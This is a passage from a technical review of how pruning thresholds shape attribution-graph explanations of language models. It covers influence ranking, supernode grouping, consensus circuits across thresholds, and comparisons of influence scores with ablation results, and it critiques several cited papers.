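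How a mechanism is divided among features depends partly on the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder reconstructs the model better, but it may spread one mechanism over more features with lower scores, so the same threshold could remove more of the mechanism.

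It is often unclear whether the model or the transcoder causes the near-copies. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies a single neuron in Gemma 3 4B that matches two transcoder features equally well, so the transcoder seems to have split one unit in two. Other cases are harder to judge. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the model combines these rough rules or the transcoder has split a single rule into pieces.

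Influence ranking overstates the importance of near-copies of a feature in successive layers, because each copy gets the chain's full influence. Ameisen and colleagues give a reason why models might need such chains. In many models, later layers write larger vectors to the residual stream, which increases the normalisation denominators and weakens older information. The model has to amplify that information repeatedly to keep it readable, and a per-layer transcoder represents each round of amplification with a new feature.

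### Grouping before or after pruning

Supernodes reduce both problems by treating similar features as one node. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, or that have similar edges or effects on the output, depending on the mechanism they want to show. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign. Without the second condition, effects of +4 and −4 on the same target could cancel out and disappear from the diagram.

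The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the total input that each feature in the target group receives from the source group. Features that get more of their input from outside the target group count for more. For example, if a target group has two features, the first might get all its input from outside, with 0.5 of it from the source group. The second might get only 20% from outside, with 0.1 of its total input from the source group. The edge is then (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2 ≈ 0.43, compared with a plain average of 0.3. The weighting stops features that mainly repeat others in their own group from diluting the edge.

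Grouping before pruning would keep the ten near-copies, because as one node they would have an influence of 0.2. But adding up the members' scores is only correct when they work in parallel. Seven copies in a chain with an influence of 0.3 each would get 2.1, although only 30% of backward walks pass through the chain. A better score for a group is the probability that a walk visits at least one member. A program can calculate this by deleting all edges into the group's members, so that each walk stops at the first member it reaches, and then adding up the members' new influences. This gives 0.2 for the parallel copies and 0.3 for the chain.

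Grouping features before pruning is difficult because someone has to sort through thousands of them without knowing which ones matter. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors and by their edges, but neither method produced all the groupings they needed. *DifFRACT* merges nodes before pruning, but only copies of the same feature at different positions.

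Most researchers therefore prune first and group the surviving nodes by hand, but grouping can't restore members that pruning has removed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* offers a compromise, pruning only lightly before grouping. In the example above, its threshold of 0.95 would keep eight of the ten near-copies, enough for a program to recognise their shared role.

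### Influential features that explain little

Some features are correctly ranked as influential but don't help a reader. For example, Ameisen and colleagues leave "math problem" features out of their diagrams. The model's answer may well depend on these features, but they are equally active for other sums, so they can't explain why the model answers 95 rather than 94.

One remedy, supported by the library by Hanna and colleagues, is to explain the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows why this can help. Features for "say a sport" promote "basketball", "football" and other sports. Features for Michael Jordan lead to basketball features, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". The table below simplifies this to two features, with invented numbers.

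| Feature | Effect on "basketball" | Effect on "football" | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "say a sport" | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| "Michael Jordan" | +2 | −1 | +3 |

"Say a sport" supplies 75% of the input to the "basketball" logit and ranks first when that logit is the target. If the target is the logit difference instead, the effects of "say a sport" on the two logits cancel before the program takes absolute values, and "Michael Jordan" supplies all of the input.

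The result depends on which alternative output is used for comparison. Comparing "basketball" with "the" would bring back the "say a sport" features, because they help explain why the model names a sport. Subtraction also removes only what the two outputs share at the last step, so a general feature that feeds the "Michael Jordan" features would keep its influence.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a linear probe's score instead of a logit. The probe measures how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed direction. The graph shows which features make the concept detectable at a chosen layer. It leaves out everything after that layer, so it can't show whether the model uses the concept in its answer.

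As another remedy, Ameisen and colleagues suggest studying families of similar prompts and ignoring features that are present in all of them. For a family of varied addition problems, this would remove the "math problem" features. But if every sum in the family ended in 5, it would also remove the features that produce the 5. The comparison can also keep features it should remove when different near-copies play the same role on different prompts, because no single copy is present in all of them.

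*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) presents graphs that show only the difference between a base model and a version trained to reason at length. The features represent what the additional training changed, and the base model's own MLPs become part of the edges. When the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders its work on one maths problem, the largest contributors to that word are features that promote backtracking. Such a graph is much easier to read, but it doesn't break down any computation that the reasoning model inherited from the base model.

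### Gaps that no threshold can close

Pruning with a threshold can only keep or remove nodes and edges that are in the full graph, and some parts of the computation are missing from that graph or unreadable in it.

Influence ranking leaves out how attention patterns form, because the local replacement model holds them fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step determines where the model attends.

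A low influence score is weak evidence that a word doesn't matter. In the acronym prompt, "National" has almost no influence on "DAG", but Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap. Before normalisation across positions, an attention score depends on the product of two vectors, one from the position that attends and one from the position it attends to. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. In the World War II example, the pairs include features that mark an answer as correct.

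Explaining attention through pairs of features has drawbacks. A hundred features at each position give 10,000 pairs for every attention head and pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues also replaced transcoders with features of the residual stream, so effects through MLP layers are no longer linear. Because more attention to one position means less to others, a full explanation also has to include why the model did not attend elsewhere, and they still have to look for important suppressive effects by hand. The research group OpenMOSS instead adds nodes for attention to the graph itself. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring attribution graphs, supports this approach for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model.

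Influence ranking also leaves out features that are inactive because other features suppressed them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits the "can't answer" features by default, so it can't show that suppressing them allowed the model to answer.

In the small graph, by contrast, Q suppresses R but leaves it active, so Q's edge to R is visible. If that edge were −4 instead of −1, R's preactivation would be −1 and R would disappear from the graph. L would be 3, and Q's only visible effect would be its direct −1 on L. Without Q, however, R would return with an activation of 3 and L would rise to 11.5, so the graph would show less than an eighth of Q's total effect.

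Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin" and considering features active on at least one prompt in each pair. A researcher who knows which inactive feature to study can use its preactivation as the target of a graph, as in *DifFRACT*, because the preactivation has a value even when the feature is inactive. Finding the right feature among millions of inactive ones is harder. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features to see which inactive ones switch on.

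The third gap is transcoder error. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. A higher node threshold would only have kept more of these error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes block the important paths in many graphs.

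Even an accurate transcoder can misrepresent how a model organises information. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain "lookup table" features, each of which responds to a particular combination of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Keeping more nodes would add more of these features without revealing the helix.

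## How the choice of threshold changes the explanation

Raising the threshold changes which steps in the graph a reader sees, but it can't recover anything missing from the full graph. Two people who prune the same graph at slightly different thresholds can end up with different accounts of how the model reached its answer.

### The small graph at five thresholds

The table shows the small graph with invented numbers after pruning at five node thresholds. The pruning follows the pseudocode by Ameisen and colleagues, which keeps a node only if its cumulative share is at or below the threshold. The edge threshold is 0.98, L is exempt from pruning, and pruned nodes count as errors in the scores.

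| Node threshold | Nodes kept besides L | What the diagram shows | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | T1, P | T1 feeds P, which feeds L | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | T1, P, R | P feeds L directly and through R | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 0.85 | T1, P, R, E | The same, with part of P and L unexplained | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | T1, P, R, E, Q | Q also suppresses R and L, for no visible reason | 0.51 | 0.79 |
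| 1.00 | All | T2 activates Q | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Q and T2 have equal influence, so at 0.95 the program keeps whichever it sorts first. The table shows the case where Q comes first. If T2 comes first, Q doesn't appear until the threshold reaches 1.0.

R has the largest direct edge to L, and without R, L falls from 8 to 3. At a threshold of 0.70, the rule still removes R, because P, T1 and R together hold 70.05% of the influence, just over the threshold. A reader of the pruned graph would conclude that P acts on L directly and that no other feature is involved. Renormalisation hides the loss of R, since P now appears to supply all of L's input instead of 30%.

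At a threshold of 0.75 or the default of 0.8, the diagram shows both of P's routes to L. A reader would correctly expect ablating R to weaken P's effect, but still wouldn't know about the suppressor Q, which can appear only above 0.906.

A reader can clearly tell from the scores that R is missing, but not that Q is. Restoring R raises completeness from 0.40 to 0.77, while adding Q raises it by only 0.02.

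Raising the node threshold can also remove an edge. Birardi and Paulo build their graphs with an edge threshold of 0.85. At that setting, the small graph has a direct edge from P to L when the node threshold is 0.70, but not when it is 0.75, because R's edges return and rank above it. The graph at 0.70 therefore contains only the direct route from P to L, while the graph at 0.75 contains only the route through R. The two graphs share only the edge from T1 to P.

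### A published sweep of one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues used four thresholds to prune the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which continues with "SG". They list one threshold for each version, presumably the node threshold, since they mark 0.8 as the default. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Completeness lost per 100 nodes removed |
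|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | – |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Each node removed in the last step reduces completeness about ten times as much as each node removed in the first. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 cuts the graph by 42% with little loss of completeness. The default threshold removes another 82 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.13, so someone willing to read 137 nodes would get a noticeably fuller explanation of this prompt.

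The table does not include replacement scores, which can fall much faster than completeness scores. If backward walks averaged two steps, completeness scores of 0.70 and 0.58 would correspond to replacement scores of 0.40 and 0.16.

Ameisen and colleagues link to the four graphs but don't list the steps that disappear between them. The node count and completeness score don't show whether a whole step is missing. If the steps are as uneven as in the "DAG" prompt, where the D has six features and the A only one, a stricter threshold could remove some of one step's features and all of another's.

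### Keeping the edges that survive every threshold

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, treats the choice of threshold as a source of uncertainty. The method builds one attribution graph, prunes it with several pairs of node and edge thresholds, and gives each edge e a stability score:

s(e) = number of versions that contain e / total number of versions

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls an edge "contingent" if it appears in at least half of the versions but not all, and treats the rest as noise. Pruning the graph repeatedly and computing the scores takes 0.19 seconds, which adds 5.5% to the time needed to build the graph.

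The idea comes from stability selection, a statistical method that fits a model to many random subsamples of the data and keeps the variables it selects most often. Under certain assumptions, that method can limit the share of false selections. Hand-picked thresholds don't meet those assumptions, so the stability scores don't have that guarantee, as Parekh acknowledges.

A consensus across pruned versions of a graph is useful only if some threshold pairs are stricter on nodes and others are stricter on edges. The pairs (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99), with the node threshold first, get looser on both, so each version normally contains the previous one. The edges common to all three are then the same edges that pruning once at (0.6, 0.95) would keep. Parekh found this on all 70 test prompts. Using (0.6, 0.99) and (0.9, 0.95) avoids the problem, because the first pair keeps few nodes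 but nearly all the edges between them, while the second keeps many nodes and a smaller share of their edges.

The paper contradicts itself about the consensus of nested graphs. It first states that the consensus equals the tightest version, then reports that it equals the loosest. Only the first can be right, because nested graphs share exactly the edges of the smallest one.

Parekh tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 prompts and Llama 3.2 1B on 20. The main measure is retained influence, the sum of the absolute weights of the kept edges divided by the same sum for the full graph. For comparison, Parekh selected the same number of edges from the union of all versions, either by influence or at random.

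| Model | Threshold pairs | Retained influence | Beats edges ranked by influence | Beats random edges | Equals a single version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3 nested | 0.817 | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Gemma | 5 crossed | 0.822 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Gemma | 9 crossed | 0.808 | 47 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Llama | 3 nested | 0.886 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
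| Llama | 5 crossed | 0.883 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama | 9 crossed | 0.892 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With crossed thresholds, the consensus is usually a new graph. But on Gemma with five pairs, the consensus beat random edges on only 20 of 50 prompts, which raises doubts about either the consensus or the measure.

The measure has a clear weakness because it adds up direct edge weights and ignores paths. In the small graph, the absolute weights total 20. Keeping only the edges from T1 to P and from R to L retains 8 of this, or 40%, although they form no path from a token to the output. Keeping only the edges from T1 to P and from P to L, which do form such a path, retains 30%.

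A consensus can be disconnected for the same reason its parts can be incompatible. With an edge threshold of 0.85, the small graph's versions at 0.70 and 0.75 each contain a full route from T1 to L, but their consensus contains only the edge from T1 to P and so does not reach L.

#### How much the versions differ

With nine crossed pairs, the average Jaccard index between two versions was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. The index measures overlap as the number of edges in both versions divided by the number in at least one. Two versions of equal size with an index of 0.33 share half of their edges.

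Parekh takes the low overlap as evidence that the versions are diverse. It could also reflect differences in size, because a 100-edge graph has an overlap of 0.33 with a 300-edge graph that contains it. Either way, a reader who sees only one version may see a small part of what another reasonable setting would show, or many edges that another would remove.

According to the abstract, consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the union of all versions. This ratio matches a run with the three nested pairs, where the consensus had 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union, so it apparently compares the strictest of three ordinary prunings with the loosest. Resampling the pairs in a grid of 25 gave a consensus of 180 to 265 edges that retained 72–74% of the influence, so the size of the "robust" core also depends on which thresholds the analyst tries.

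Another pair of figures can't both be right as stated. The 625 core edges are said to retain 78% of the influence, and the contingent edges to carry 45% of the total. No edge is in both groups, so the two shares can't total more than 100%, but they add up to 123%. The 45% may use a different measure or a different total, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

#### What the patching test supports

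Parekh also tested the consensus nodes by running the models. For each of 20 prompts, Parekh replaced these nodes' activations with those from another prompt that had a different answer, then measured how far the output logits moved towards that answer.

| Nodes patched | Mean shift towards the other answer |
|---|---|
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 |
| Random nodes, same number | 6.8 |
| Nodes matched on influence, same number | 1.6 |
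| All nodes in the union | 34.2 |

The consensus nodes achieved 57% of the shift produced by the whole union, so they matter to the output. The comparison doesn't show that surviving many thresholds is the reason, which would require a control with a single strictly pruned graph of the same size. An appendix table for three threshold pairs reports the same gap of 17.8 between consensus and matched nodes. If those were the nested pairs, the consensus in this test was itself a single strictly pruned graph.

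The best single version for each prompt also retained more influence than the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of the 20 Llama prompts. Retained influence depends only on the edge weights, so a program can calculate it for every version and pick the one that retains the most. This answers Parekh's objection that an analyst can't know in advance which version is best.

Stability also measures much of what influence measures. In the grid of 25 pairs, edges that survived every time had about 70 times the mean influence of edges that survived once. A gap like this is almost inevitable, because every version ranks by influence. Stability correlated at only 0.29 with an approximate measure of ablation effects.

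In the small graph, across the five versions in the first table of this section, R's edges score 0.8 and count as contingent, while the edges leaving Q score 0.4 and count as noise. The versions are nested, so the consensus is the graph at 0.70, in which T1 feeds P and P feeds L. Surviving many thresholds shows that a step ranks high, but a step that drops out isn't necessarily an artefact.

Parekh's prompts are short factual completions, such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia, and both models are small. Graphs pruned at different thresholds might overlap less on longer prompts, where influence can spread over more features, but these experiments didn't include any.

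### Setting an error rate instead of a share

*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (2026) proposes a threshold with a statistical meaning. According to the paper, existing ways of pruning circuits can cut paths, ignore inhibitory edges and include "ghost" components that fail under intervention. Its method scores each edge by its marginal contribution to a task and applies one global threshold to the whole network. A second threshold, based on a null hypothesis, controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of including at least one edge with no real effect.

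This control has to be strict because a network has so many edges. Testing 16,000 irrelevant edges at the usual 5% level would accept about 800 of them. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each edge would be tested at about the 0.0003% level.

An analyst still has to choose the error rate, but a 5% chance of including any false edge is easier to interpret than 80% of a sum that counts long chains many times. The proposal doesn't carry over directly to attribution graphs, because it concerns how edges inside a trained network contribute to a task, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt. Once the prompt and the transcoder are fixed, the edge weights are exact, with no sampling error to test against. A researcher would first have to define what an irrelevant edge looks like, for example by comparing many related prompts or building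 graphs from scrambled features. A strict limit on false edges also wouldn't prevent real edges from being missed, and might remove more weak members of a shared mechanism.

### Settings in published work

Most papers keep the node threshold at 0.8, but they differ on the edge threshold and on other limits.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) studies how models trained on five languages represent meaning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) uses pruned graphs to detect errors in a model's written reasoning.

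| Work | Node threshold | Edge threshold | Other limits or cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.98 | Partial construction for some long prompts |
| *DifFRACT* | 0.8 | 0.98 | Separate rankings for text and images; 1,000 backward passes |
| Mao and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.95 | 4,096 feature nodes |
| *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* | 0.8 | 0.95 | – |
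| Harrasse and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.95 | One figure pruned at 50% |
| Birardi and Paulo | 0.8 | 0.85 | 5,000 feature nodes; a second cut at 0.95 |
| Zhao and colleagues | "e.g., 80%" | Not given separately | – |

Graphs pruned at the same threshold may not be comparable. Mao and colleagues remove features before pruning, so their 80% is a share of the influence in the reduced graph. Birardi and Paulo cut twice, first at 80% and then at 95%. If the 95% refers to what the first cut leaves, the two cuts together keep about 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of the influence. They say the second cut usually leaves 200–700 features, but their Dallas graph had 1,182 at their threshold.

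The pruning threshold matters when researchers use a graph to claim that something is absent. Harrasse and colleagues found no cluster of English features in the late layers of some graphs from a model trained on 90% English text, and they suggest that the model doesn't always rely on English to represent meaning. But pruning could also have removed such a cluster, especially if many weak features shared its role. Searching the unpruned graphs for those features would distinguish the two explanations.

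The pruning threshold cannot affect their broader finding, because it does not rely on attribution graphs. They also measured how evenly each feature responds to the five languages and found the most multilingual features in the middle layers. This pattern held across training mixtures, including one with no English, but was absent from their four-layer models.

The figure pruned at 50% compares graphs in French, English and German for a prompt about the four seasons. A low threshold makes three graphs fit on a page, but it may remove more from one language's graph than from another's if influence in that graph is spread over more features. The figure can therefore illustrate features that are present in all three languages, but it is weaker evidence of differences between them.

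### When the size or shape of the graph is the result

In a case study, a poor threshold may hide a step. In a study that counts nodes or edges, it can reverse the finding.

As an invented example, suppose one graph has five features that each hold 17% of the influence and 150 that each hold 0.1%, while a second graph has twenty features that each hold 5%. The smallest set that reaches 80% of the influence has 5 features in the first graph and 16 in the second. At 95%, it has 105 features in the first and 19 in the second. A researcher who used only one threshold would conclude that the second prompt needs either about three times as many features as the first (at 80%) or less than a fifth as many (at 95%).

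The threshold also changes the graph's density, even though the model's computation stays the same. Pruning the small graph at 0.75 leaves four nodes and four edges, so 67% of the six possible pairs are connected. Before pruning, the graph has seven nodes and nine edges, so 43% of the 21 possible pairs are connected.

#### Measuring how much computation a model uses

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) avoid relying on one threshold. They ask how small a part of a model can reproduce its output. Their graphs contain attention and MLP operations instead of transcoder features, and they score each edge by the size of the vector it carries, relative to the other vectors entering the same node. They start at the last token in the last layer and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge available until the graph reaches a set size.

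They did this at 26 sizes, using ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and about 5,000 Wikipedia passages. At each size, they ran the model with only the selected edges and compared its probabilities with the full model's by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. They also compared the selected edges with a random selection that always kept residual connections and gave priority to MLPs.

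The error fell steeply as the subgraph grew from 0.01% to 1% of all edges, then more slowly. About 0.1% of edges was enough to recover the most likely token, and 1% recovered the tokens that make up the top 40–60% of the probability. If Kervadec and colleagues had tested only 0.1%, they might have concluded that the models need very little of their computation, but recovering most of the probability distribution takes far more of it. Because they measured the whole curve, they could conclude that a small core of operations gives a rough prediction and many further operations refine it.

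Their subgraphs also have to reproduce the model's probabilities, whereas an attribution graph that keeps 80% of total influence doesn't. The subgraph sizes are still upper limits, because a greedy search may miss a smaller subgraph that works equally well.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* also compares how many attention components account for 90% of the attribution along an edge in GPT-2 and in a version retrained to use fewer connections between tokens. Averaged over ten pruned attribution graphs, the count for the retrained version was 16.1 times lower for pairs of attending and attended positions and 3.4 times lower for attention heads.

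The paper plots the full cumulative curves, so readers can check other cut-offs, which is useful because the ratio isn't constant. In its example "The opposite of 'large' is", 80% of the attribution takes five heads in the retrained model and more than forty in the original, a ratio of at least eight. Part of that difference comes from using a single example, so the paper's result is best read as showing that the retrained model consistently uses fewer heads, but not by a fixed factor.

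#### Detecting reasoning errors from graph statistics

Zhao and colleagues used a classifier to predict whether each step of a model's written reasoning was correct, based on properties of the step's attribution graph. They built the graphs by replacing the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders. After pruning each graph, they calculated the number of active features, their distribution over the layers, the mean and spread of their influence and activation, and measures of how densely the graph was connected.

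The table compares it with the strongest baseline for each task. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| True/false expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| School maths word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The graphs evidently contain information about errors. It is less clear what each statistic means, because each depends on the threshold as well as on the computation. A step may keep many nodes because the model is doing something unusual, because the prompt is long, or because the model is unsure and the graph covers more candidate tokens. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, since output entropy alone scores only 60.0 on arithmetic.

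Removing one group of statistics at a time suggests that the classifier doesn't depend heavily on the graph's connections. The arithmetic score falls from 92.5 to 90.9 without the connectivity measures, and to 88.3 without the influence and activation statistics. But the program calculates most of the influence and activation statistics on the pruned graph too, so a different threshold would also change their averages.

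The classifier transfers poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scores 57.0 on word problems, below the best baseline. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks have different structures. Another possible cause is that an 80% threshold removes a larger share of the graphs in one task than in another, which would shift the statistics even if the errors were alike. Training the classifier at several thresholds and testing whether the same statistics remain predictive would help distinguish these explanations.

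A classifier can be useful even if its inputs partly reflect the pruning, as long as the threshold stays the same in training and use. A claim such as "incorrect steps have denser graphs" needs more support, because it describes the model and so should hold at other reasonable thresholds.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting thresholds

Since pruning takes little time once the graph exists, a researcher can check an explanation at several thresholds:

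1. Save the unpruned graph and each node's cumulative share. Under the pseudocode's rule, this share is the lowest threshold at which the node appears, so readers can apply any other node threshold themselves.
2. Prune at several node thresholds, such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Vary the edge threshold separately, because renormalisation makes its effect depend on the nodes that remain.
3. Record the number of nodes and edges and both scores for each version, using the original shares and counting everything removed as an error. A sudden drop in completeness, like the one when R disappears, marks a version that needs a closer look.
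4. Search the unpruned graph for steps that seem to be missing. These include suppressors, weak features that may share a role, and anything the explanation claims is absent. Restore them with their original edge weights and recalculate the scores.
5. Write down each claim separately and note the versions that support it. A step that appears only at high thresholds may still be real, but needs its own evidence from an intervention.
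6. Report both thresholds, the rule for the node that crosses the cut-off, any exempt nodes, and all limits on features, logits or backward passes.

For the small graph, a researcher could report that P feeds L directly at all five node thresholds when the edge threshold is 0.98, and that P also acts through R at node thresholds of 0.75 and above. Q suppresses both R and L, but the default graph leaves it out. The researcher restored Q after searching the unpruned graph for negative edges.

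## Checking influence scores against interventions on the model

Influence describes the local replacement model, and the original model may respond differently when one of its features changes. For example, a component that is inactive on the prompt may become active and compensate for a missing feature. Researchers check whether influence predicts the original model's responses by changing features in that model while it runs and measuring the result.

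The most common intervention is ablation, which sets a feature's activation to zero. Ablating every active feature takes one forward pass per feature. Building the full graph takes a similar number of backward passes, so a thorough check is practical for a short prompt.

### Constrained patching

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to several MLP outputs, which complicates ablation. Suppose a feature contributes to the outputs of layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 2's output may affect layer 3's output, so subtracting the feature's contribution at layer 2 may also change layer 3. Subtracting its contribution at layer 3 as well would then remove part of the same effect twice, and this error can become large over many layers.

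Ameisen and colleagues avoid the double counting with constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers for the intervention.
3. At each layer in the range, adjust the recorded MLP output for the feature's new activation. For an ablation, this means subtracting the feature's original contribution.
4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these precomputed values, and let later MLPs respond normally. Keep the attention patterns as recorded.

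Ending the range early leaves out some of the feature's later contributions, while ending it late blocks the feature's indirect effects, because MLPs inside the range can't respond. In the "DAG" prompt, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through groups of features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected these features' effect on the output to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the end of the range approached the last layer.

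An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range after each change. It captures more of the indirect effects, but errors build up because the transcoder encodes and decodes repeatedly. The library by Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching, so results are comparable only if researchers state which method they used.

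### Predicting the effect on the output

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts, using constrained patching over various ranges of layers. They measured each ablation's effect as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the feature. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

Influence predicted these effects best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the logit, and both did better than its activation. This supports adding up indirect paths when ranking nodes. The comparison used correlations between logarithms, so it tests whether features with more influence tend to have larger effects, not whether doubling the influence doubles the effect. KL divergence also has no sign, so it can't distinguish a feature that supports the predicted token from one that suppresses it.

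Direct effects can be a much worse guide when the units are whole layers. *reward-lens* (2026) examines reward models, which score a language model's answers. In the Skywork reward model, the rank correlation between the direct contributions of 64 attention and MLP layers and the effects of patching them averaged −0.26. In one comparison, the last MLP had the largest direct contribution, but the first MLP had the largest patching effect. Early layers can also affect the score indirectly, through later layers, and a ranking by direct contributions leaves out these effects. The experiments did not test path sums.

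### What a rank correlation of 0.72 supports

In a second test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature and measured how much later features' activations changed relative to their original values. Each intervention ran from the feature's own layer to two layers later. The Spearman correlation between influence and the size of the change was 0.72. This measure compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they show no overall tendency to agree.

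With a correlation of 0.72, influence is a good guide to ablation effect when two features' scores are far apart, but it can easily be wrong near a cut-off. If influence and ablation effect have this correlation and, after rescaling, follow a joint normal distribution, only about half of the features in the top tenth by influence would also be in the top tenth by ablation effect, compared with a tenth by chance. Default pruning keeps about a tenth of the nodes, so errors of this size could change many of the features a reader sees.

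A rank correlation also doesn't show how much of the effect a threshold of 0.8 preserves. If four features have influences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it takes three of them to reach 80% of the total. If their ablation effects were the squares of these numbers, the rank correlation would be 1, but the top two features would account for 83% of the total effect.

The figure of 0.72 also applies to pairs of features, while pruning ranks each node by its influence on the logits. The figure therefore doesn't directly measure how accurate the pruning scores are.

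*DifFRACT* also ran its ablation test in the original model, because the local replacement model would agree with the graph by construction. The rank correlation between influence and actual effect averaged 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. Pairs with similar influence could differ tenfold or more in their actual effects, especially at low and medium influence. The strongest pairs followed the predictions more closely, so a threshold that cuts among weaker features relies on the less accurate part of the ranking.

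### Why direct effects are nearly certain to pass

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions follows from the method. When attention patterns are fixed, constrained patching applies to the original model almost the same linear effect that an edge measures. Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe direct effects as "nearly forced to be confirmed", and as guaranteed when the range of patched layers ends at the target's layer.

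Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. If a researcher inhibits A, B's activation falls almost automatically, so the researcher learns more from checking whether C's activation and the token's logit also fall.

The test between features includes targets inside the patched range, which are changed almost only by the direct effect. Part of the 0.72 correlation therefore results from the test's design. Measuring the correlation only for targets beyond the range would be a stricter test.

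Stronger evidence comes from the addition prompt "36+59=". Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a number ending in 6. This weakened the features for "6 plus 9", as the direct edges predict, but also the later features for sums ending in 5. Features for a sum near 92 remained mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The graph correctly separated the calculation of the last digit from the estimate of the total. It was less useful for predicting the exact wrong answer, since inhibiting the features for 9 made the model answer 91, which has no simple explanation.

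In other kinds of graph, even direct edges need testing. Der and colleagues use a first-order approximation to calculate edges between features that describe whole turns of a conversation. They changed source features and compared the effects with the 40 strongest edges in each graph. The two agreed well overall, but less well in longer conversations, where effects that the approximation omits can accumulate.

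### Agreement weakens over later layers

To test the local replacement model as a whole, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in it and in the original model, then compared how later layers responded. One layer after the intervention, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

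These two figures are consistent with responses of equal length, for which a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The replacement model may therefore get the size of the response one layer later about right and its direction partly wrong. For comparison, predicting no response would give an error of 1.

Agreement worsens in later layers. The direction of the disturbance drifts gradually, while its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors come from fixing the normalisation denominators. In the original model, the denominators change with the residual stream and can limit how much a disturbance grows. Per-layer transcoders have a similar problem. Their squared error is lower one layer after the intervention but accumulates slightly faster.

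The influence sum doesn't account for this loss of accuracy. It multiplies the shares along a path in the same way whether the path crosses two layers or seventeen. In the small graph with invented numbers, T1 has an influence of 0.506, of which 0.281 comes from the three-step path through P and R. If the sum stopped after two steps, T1's influence would be 0.225, the same as Q's, and T1 would rank below R. P and R would keep their scores because they have no paths to L longer than two steps.

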